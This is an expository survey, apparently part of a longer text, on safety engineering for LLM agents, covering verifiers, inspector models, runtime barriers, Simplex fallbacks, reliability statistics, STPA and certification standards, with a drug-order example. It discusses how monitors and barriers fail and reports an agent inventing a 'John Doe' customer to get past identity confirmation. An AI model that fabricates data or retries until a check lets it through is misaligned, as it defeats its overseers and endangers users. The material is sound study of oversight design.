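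A 5G core is the software that registers phones on a mobile network and sets up their data sessions. Pandey and Küpper (2026), in *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner*, used a model to decide when small separate programs called handlers should take over part of this work. Code measures the load from the system's logs and sets the general mode of operation. The model then classifies the situation, for example as a surge in new sessions, and selects handlers for it. The test system observed a live core but sent only artificial events to the handlers and never reconfigured the core.

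Each situation permits only certain handlers. During a surge in released sessions, for example, a plan may use the handler for releasing sessions but not the one for creating them. A plan specifies one of eight situations, one of four modes and one of the 16 possible combinations of four handlers. Choosing these fields independently allows 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 plans, but only 208 of them obey the rule.

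Pandey and Küpper first removed the enforcement and stated the permitted options in the prompt. Across two models, 13 of 44 plans for standard scenarios broke the rule. None of the 24 plans for deliberately extreme inputs did, apparently because the models selected few or no handlers for these. Most violations came from the same three borderline scenarios, so tests that concentrate on extreme inputs could miss this kind of error.

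On live data, one of the models broke the rule in one of 20 cases. This is consistent with the higher figure from the standard scenarios, which included borderline cases and conflicting signals that may be uncommon in normal operation. The live sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from 0% to 25%.

The system's original schema would have caught none of the 13 violations, because it checked each field separately and every field had a permitted value. A schema with a separate list of handlers for each situation makes the forbidden combinations impossible. The deployed system also had a validator that removes any handler the situation does not permit. In normal operation, the validator removed nothing, because all 33 plans from the model obeyed the rule.

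A permitted plan can still be wrong. When the researchers supplied corrupted measurements, such as negative counts, all 30 plans were valid, but six activated handlers for no good reason. Six simple checks on the measurements would have detected all ten kinds of corruption, though the same researchers wrote both the checks and the corruptions.

Checking each plan separately also misses problems that develop over time. In the live test, the system switched modes in 10 of 19 pairs of consecutive observations. Requiring two observations to agree before each switch would have prevented nine of these switches.

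If the program cannot read the model's answer, it activates every handler that the mode permits. This wastes some capacity but keeps the service running. In a drug-order pipeline, the safe default is instead to place no order and alert a pharmacist.

This decision may not need a model. On ten new scenarios in the experiment, four models each matched the researchers' preferred choice in five or six, while a two-part rule based on the models' earlier behaviour matched it in seven. The difference is too small to show that the rule is better, but the rule needs almost no computation and is easier to inspect.

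### A fixed alternation of proposer and inspector

Some developers use a second model to check the first model's work, as with the Creator and Inspector in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*. The Inspector reviews the Creator's equations against nine physical requirements. One is that deforming an elastic material and returning it to its original shape must not create energy. Rejected proposals go back to the Creator with the reasons.

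With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of material models that passed the study's numerical tests rose from 90% without the Inspector to 95% with it. With Kimi K2.5, it rose from 47% to 60%. The Inspector increased token use by 58% for Opus and 52% for Kimi, but added at most 25 cents to the cost of a run.

The Opus Inspector also rejected many valid proposals. The researchers tested a sample of the proposals it had rejected, and 97% met all the requirements. Each false alarm meant another round of work for the Creator, which is a minor problem here but could delay treatment in a hospital. The Kimi Inspector raised fewer false alarms (37% of the rejected proposals in its sample were valid) but approved many more invalid proposals.

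In another version, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to do so only when unsure. The share of valid models rose to 83% for Kimi but slipped to 93% for Opus, which sometimes skipped a test it needed because it was confident in a wrong answer. The researchers limited the tests because they wanted to study the models' judgement. A developer who mainly wanted valid equations would run the tests in code on every proposal.

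### The price of a model-based verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of a model-based check in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In this design, the same model plans, proposes an action and verifies it before it takes effect. If the verifier rejects the action, the model can revise it. Tested with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, the design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent that acted directly.

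The verifier helped only slightly. Sah and colleagues counted a run as a safe success if it achieved the customer's goal without breaking a rule, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing an order. In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of tasks without a verifier and 21.5% with one that had the shop's rules. Its safe success rate rose from zero to 0.6%, and the highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%.

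Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, which is hard to reconcile with so few safe successes. The verifier probably missed many cases of the most common violation, in which the model invented a customer's details. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the model looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave the model access to an account. Sah and colleagues propose having code reject any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session, which would be more reliable than asking a model whether the identifier looks right.

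They conclude that agents recover poorly after the verifier blocks an action. But runs with a blocked action and no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The recovery rates are therefore low mostly because these models rarely succeeded at all, and stronger models might recover much better.

If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and ending those runs instead would have made almost no difference to the results. In a dosing system, however, even one such run could let a wrong order reach a patient.

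### Checking the plan before any tool runs

Fixed constraints can seem to make a system less predictable, depending on the measure used. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested two small models on calculating expected losses for 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. In the constrained version, code set four stages, required a particular tool in each, validated the output and stopped the run after a set number of failed attempts. Another version added a plan check, in which the model had to list the stages and tools in a fixed format and code checked the list before any tool could run.

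Dhage ran each combination 100 times and measured the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

| Task and model | No constraints | Constraints | Constraints and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Clauses, Qwen 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma 27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Clauses, Gemma 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The constraints alone improved repeatability in one case, reduced it in two and had no clear effect in the fourth. Dhage then compared the records and found that the tools, stages and results already barely varied. The differences were mostly in the wording of the model's plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

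The plan check removed these differences partly because the system began recording a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own words. With four fixed stages and one tool in each, only one plan could pass. The jump to 1.00 is therefore little evidence that the system became safer, especially as task success was already 97–100%. In Mandl and colleagues' terms, the original measure had too fine a projection, since it counted differences in wording that didn't affect any later step. A plan check would be more valuable in a system with several possible plans, where it could stop a bad one before any tool changed anything.

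The version with the plan check used about 15–17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. It was 14–25% faster with Qwen but 41–47% slower with Gemma. Dhage suspects that Gemma needed more attempts to produce a valid plan, but did not measure this.

### Tired approvers

Human approval can catch errors that code misses, but only if people keep paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code from AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve. Better code or well-founded trust could explain this, but the reviewers' comments suggested they were checking less carefully. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

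Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" names the script but not the files it will change.

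Developers can ask people to review only the cases that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The drug-order system could block any dose above 400 mg, let the model read the chart and ask a pharmacist about conflicting patient weights. If the rules for low-risk actions are too broad, a dangerous action can go through without anyone seeing it.

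Approval records alone do not show whether people are still checking carefully. If a pharmacist sees 200 proposals a week and one is wrong, the pharmacist can approve them all and be right 99.5% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking those actions so that an approval cannot cause harm.

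## Showing that each design is safe enough to deploy

Someone has to state how safe a system must be and then argue from the evidence that it meets that standard, because test scores and approval records alone do not settle whether it is safe enough to use. Engineers in safety-critical industries call this argument a safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers start the document when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service. They base it on a list of hazards, an assessment of each risk and an agreed level of acceptable risk. Without that work, the document becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision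 already made. Feakins and colleagues point to aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design. Tests such as firing birds at the blades are only part of the safety argument.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability has to specify which respects and conditions it covers. For the drug-order assistant, the claim might be that for adult inpatients at one hospital, fewer than one order in 10,000 contains a dose above the one the protocol gives.

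### What engineers can verify and what they can only sample

Engineers can check code far more thoroughly than they can check a model. The dose calculation, for example, takes a weight and a kidney reading. Weights from 30 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg and whole-number kidney readings from 0 to 150 give 256,851 combinations. A computer can quickly check the result for each one against an independently written formula. Nobody can list every note a doctor might write, so testers can only check how well the model reads a sample of them.

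| Design | What engineers can verify | What they can only sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Order of steps, protocol rule, dose formula, limit check, form | Reading of the weight and the kidney function |
| Three macro-tools | The sequence inside each tool, and the rule that blocks an order without a dose | The same two readings, choice of patient and drug, tool calls, stopping |
| Agent with eight primitive tools | Each small operation, and any validator around the calls | Readings, protocol, sum, limit comparison, typed dose, order of calls, stopping |

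Most of the extra decisions in the macro-tool version can't cause an overdose. If the model calls the tools in the wrong order, "write order" fails and the patient waits. The claim about excessive doses therefore needs strong evidence only for the two readings and the choice of patient and drug. In the agent, almost any decision can lead to a wrong dose, so testers have to sample whole runs.

Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, similarly argue that with well-designed tools, part of the safety of laboratory software depends on access control, validation and other ordinary software controls rather than on the model's behaviour.

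### Counting failure-free trials

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. Sohail and Haider's experiment had 25 scenarios. With no failures in that many trials, the limit is 11.3%. Showing a lower limit takes many more trials, and a single failure raises the number needed by more than half.

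| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate in the last row, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

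Some safety targets are too strict to verify by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a given time without failing should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

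A good track record adds less confidence than developers might hope. By the same kind of reasoning, if a company's last five products all met their safety targets, the expected chance that the next one will do so is 6/7, or about 86%. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

Repairing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a team that rewrites a prompt after a failure can't simply add the old version's successes to the new version's.

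Computers have since made it much easier to run many tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be trusted. A model could read 30,000 doctors' notes in a day or so, but a pharmacist who spent three minutes establishing the right answer for each would need 1,500 hours.

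### Trials that resemble use

The arithmetic applies only if the trials resemble the cases the system will handle. Engineers describe those cases with an operational profile, which divides the possible inputs into groups and assigns each group a probability of occurring in use. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses such a profile to decide where to add tests when the conditions of use change.

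Suppose 10% of doctors' notes are confusing, and the model misreads one in 1,000 of those but never misreads an ordinary note. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If testers draw 30,000 notes at random from real use, about 3,000 will be confusing, and the model has a 5% chance of making no errors. If only 1% of the test notes are confusing, perhaps because someone removed most of the confusing ones, that chance rises to 74%.

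Trials are also not always independent. If a tester makes 30,000 notes by rewording 1,000 originals 30 times, and the model's errors depend on the original, there are effectively 1,000 trials. The upper limit is then about 0.3%, which is 30 times the target.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes may come from a run of easy inputs. An assessor with no other evidence to rule this out may gain little from further successes. But *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can sometimes still end up almost as confident as one who assumes they are. Either way, the team needs to know how it collected the test cases as well as how many it has.

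Little evidence of this kind exists so far for medical agents. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert evaluations. They call for tests in real clinical work. A hospital could start by running the assistant alongside its existing process but not letting it place orders. This would provide realistic cases without exposing patients to the assistant's mistakes.

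### From a hazard to a rule on tool calls

Before testing, the team has to decide which failures matter. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used in aviation and other high-risk fields to find hazards in the interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, by Aarya Doshi and colleagues (January 2026), adapts STPA to agents.

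One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, update events and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Each tool worked as designed, and the harm came from passing information from one to another.

The analysis starts with the people the system affects and what they value. It turns each value into a possible loss, then identifies the behaviour that could cause it. The developers choose which losses to address and write a requirement for each. Finally, they translate the requirements into rules that a program can check. The table applies these steps to the invented drug-order assistant.

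| Step | Calendar agent | Drug-order assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person and value | The user values privacy | The patient values safe treatment |
| Loss | Private information leaks | The patient receives an overdose |
| Behaviour that could cause it | An email includes private event details | The agent writes an order with an unchecked dose |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user agrees | Every order uses a dose that passed the check for that patient |
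| Enforceable rule | Block any email containing data that is private to the recipient | Block "write order" unless the case record holds a passed check for the same patient and dose |

Some rules forbid an action, and others require one, such as notifying every attendee after an event changes. A third kind allows safe actions without the user's confirmation, and a fourth requires confirmation.

Enforcing the privacy rule requires knowing which data is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool be labelled with what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A wrong label would defeat the rule. For tools from outside suppliers, they suggest using trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels.

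They tested the idea on a formal model of the system in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible run up to a set size. The analyser quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were absent but none when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The proof covers only a simplified model, up to the set size. They had yet to build the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent, and they accept that some high-stakes uses may call for very limited autonomy or no agent.

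### Analysing the workflow before it runs

A rule is useless if a bug in the program lets the run bypass it. APSIS, the workflow checker from *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (November 2026), looks for such bugs. It converts the code into a graph of steps, connections and shared data, labels what each step does, and compares the graph with 12 patterns of known defects.

In one example, an "analyze" step passes its work to a "verify" step, which always sends it back. Each step is valid, but APSIS reports that no path leads from the loop to the end of the workflow. A real workflow with a similar loop cost $47,000, when a run with a proper limit should have cost less than $50.

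The developers tested it on 135 defective workflows and their corrected versions.

| Method | Defective workflows flagged | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checks built into the frameworks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS's warnings were correct 91% of the time, and a typical analysis took 0.7 seconds. It found 84% of defects, but only 50% when it used just the connections between steps, without the labels for what each step does. It also found 36 unknown bugs in open-source projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them. In one of these bugs, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer, which shows that even a coded sequence can skip a check.

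The 91% figure comes from a test in which half the workflows were defective. If only 5% of a company's workflows had defects, about 36% of warnings would be right at the same detection rates. The test also included only defects that are visible in the graph, and APSIS still missed about 22 of the 135. A clean result therefore rules out some mistakes but doesn't prove that a workflow is correct. The method suits pipelines best, because an agent that chooses freely among its tools has a much simpler graph, with most of its sequence of steps not decided until it runs.

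### Replacing some trials with proof

Testing becomes more manageable if simple, verified code stands between the model and the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a system with two components, either of which can bring it to a safe state. One is complex, and engineers can only estimate how often it fails. The other is so simple, and the engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may never fail at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, give the resulting bound:

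probability of system failure ≤ (probability that the complex part fails) × (probability that the simple part is imperfect)

If an agent proposes a dangerous order in at most 1 of 100 cases, and engineers have good grounds for 99% confidence that the barrier is perfect, the chance of a dangerous order getting past the barrier is at most 1 in 10,000 per case. About 300 failure-free trials would support the agent's figure, though only with 95% confidence. Supporting the 1 in 10,000 figure by testing the whole system would take about 30,000.

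The barrier has to cover the hazard. Even a perfect 400 mg limit check would not stop the mistaken order for 350 mg. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes, and that the formal description it applies to may differ from the real system and its surroundings.

A second language model is a poor substitute for verified code. Nobody can plausibly claim it is perfect. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would assume that they fail independently, but Littlewood and Strigini reported that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

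Retries can also get an unsafe action past a barrier that is usually right. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If a model submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. After 50 proposals, it is 92%. They solve this by having the barrier work out the whole set of safe actions before it considers the model's proposal. Its error rate is then the chance that this set contains any unsafe action, which repeated proposals don't increase.

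Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting safety guarantee holds for any model, even a malicious one. The model must be able to act only through the barrier, the barrier must not rely on unverified information from the model, and the system must have a separately certified fallback for when no proposal is acceptable. A rule that skips the check when the model's stated confidence is high would break the guarantee.

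The drug-order pipeline does not fully meet these conditions because its dose code uses a weight that the model copied from the note. Taking the weight directly from the chart would remove this dependence on the model.

Even then, the barrier cannot distinguish between cases with identical inputs. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but the second has recently lost 12 kg and needs 145 mg instead of 175 mg. If the barrier accepts 175 mg for 95% of patients like the first, it must also accept that dose for 95% of patients like the second. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. To address it, the system can obtain more information, allow only actions that are safe in both cases, or use the fallback.

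### Simplex and the need for a safe fallback

Control engineers have used a related design, the Simplex architecture, since the 1990s. In its basic form, as described in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a complex, high-performance controller that has not been proven safe runs the system while a monitor checks the system's state. When the system approaches an unsafe region, a simple, verified controller takes over.

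*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe within defined conditions, not do everything the complex one can. *GURU* (2026) applies this idea throughout a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. The agents make proposals, validated programs such as solvers form the trusted tier, and a rules engine decides between them.

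Simplex works only if the system has a safe state and can reach it in time. For most drug orders, the assistant can withhold the order and alert a pharmacist. An agent that adjusts an infusion to maintain a patient's blood pressure has no such easy option. Stopping the drug could be fatal, continuing at the last rate could be wrong, and a nurse may take minutes to arrive. The designers would need to show that a simple controller could keep the patient safe no matter what state the system was in when it took over. A controller that takes over after an agent has deleted a record or sent a private email can't undo the harm.

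The monitor also needs a measurable sign of approaching danger. An aircraft's height and speed can provide one, but no comparable measurement shows that a language model is about to misinterpret a scan. Yu and colleagues say that adapting Simplex to such reasoning failures remains an open problem.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check is enough because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot observes its surroundings. The second checks whether the robot may operate in the current conditions, so the robot skips a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movement as it happens.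 If conditions become unsuitable, the system can restrict the plan, hand over to a person or move to a state of minimal risk.

All three layers have to work. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 0.3%, so each layer needs a stricter target than the whole system. According to Bensalem and colleagues, estimating these probabilities from real runs, whose steps are not independent, is an unsolved problem.

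### Retesting after a model change

Changing the model affects every estimate that came from sampling the old one, but not proofs about code that never relies on the model's output. Thirty thousand successful readings with one version can't be counted as tests of the next, even if the new version scores higher on general benchmarks.

For the pipeline, the team has to repeat the reading tests, but it can reuse notes whose correct values are already known. It should also add new notes in case the developers have tuned the prompt to the old ones. The macro-tool version also needs new tests of how the model picks patients, drugs and tools. For the agent, the team has to repeat whole runs, because a small change in an early decision can lead to sequences of steps that never occurred in the earlier tests.

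Prompts, sampling settings and tool descriptions can change the model's behaviour too. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording these for each run, along with tool permissions and the results of the checks. The team can then tell which evidence applies to which version. This is harder if a supplier changes a hosted model without changing its name, so a safety-critical system needs a fixed version or a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes.

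### What the standards require

The table summarises the requirements of four widely used standards: IEC 62304 (2006 edition, amended in 2015) for medical software, IEC 61508 (2010) for functional safety in general, ISO 26262 (2018) for road vehicles and DO-178C (2011) for airborne software.

| Standard | Development tools | Separation of components | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Plan and control tools that could affect the software, without formal qualification levels | In the highest-risk class, identify the separation that risk control needs and show that it works | Approve each change, assess its risks and repeat any verification it invalidates |
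| IEC 61508 | Classify tools by whether they could introduce a fault or fail to reveal one | Apply the strictest requirements to all functions unless they are shown to be independent | Analyse the impact and verify the affected parts again |
| ISO 26262 | Assess what harm a tool error could do and whether developers would notice it, then qualify the tool if necessary | Show that less critical parts cannot interfere with more critical ones | Analyse the impact before approving a change |
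| DO-178C | Qualify a tool if it replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output | Partition components to contain faults | Analyse the impact and verify the affected parts again |

These rules treat a model that helps write software differently from one inside the finished product. If a model drafts code for an aircraft, DO-178C requires the team to qualify it as a tool only if they rely on it to replace some of the required verification. A model that reads doctors' notes in a hospital is part of the product, so qualifying it as a development tool would not be enough.

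IEC 62304 classes components that the manufacturer did not develop for the device as "software of unknown provenance". A commercial language model appears to fit this category. The manufacturer has to state what it requires of the component and, for riskier software, review the supplier's published list of known faults. Such a list is useful for a database, but it could not cover all of a language model's errors, because they depend on the input.

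None of these editions says how to test a prompt, how many outputs to sample or what to do when a supplier updates a language model. The closest is IEC 61508, which advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. At the highest level, a safety function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

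Littlewood and Strigini criticise IEC 61508 and DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for relying on recommended practices without establishing how reliable the resulting software is. Their criticism matters even more for language models, because a team could follow every documented procedure and still not know how often the model misreads a weight.

Newer guidance addresses machine learning more directly. *GURU* cites material from European and American aviation regulators, and a joint standard still in development by the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks them to describe each planned change, how they will develop and test it, and what risks it brings. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes made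 according to it do not need a new submission.

For the drug-order pipeline, such a plan could specify the notes, the pass mark and the checks for each new model version. A plan for an agent would be harder to write because the manufacturer would have to define in advance which changes in the agent's behaviour were acceptable.
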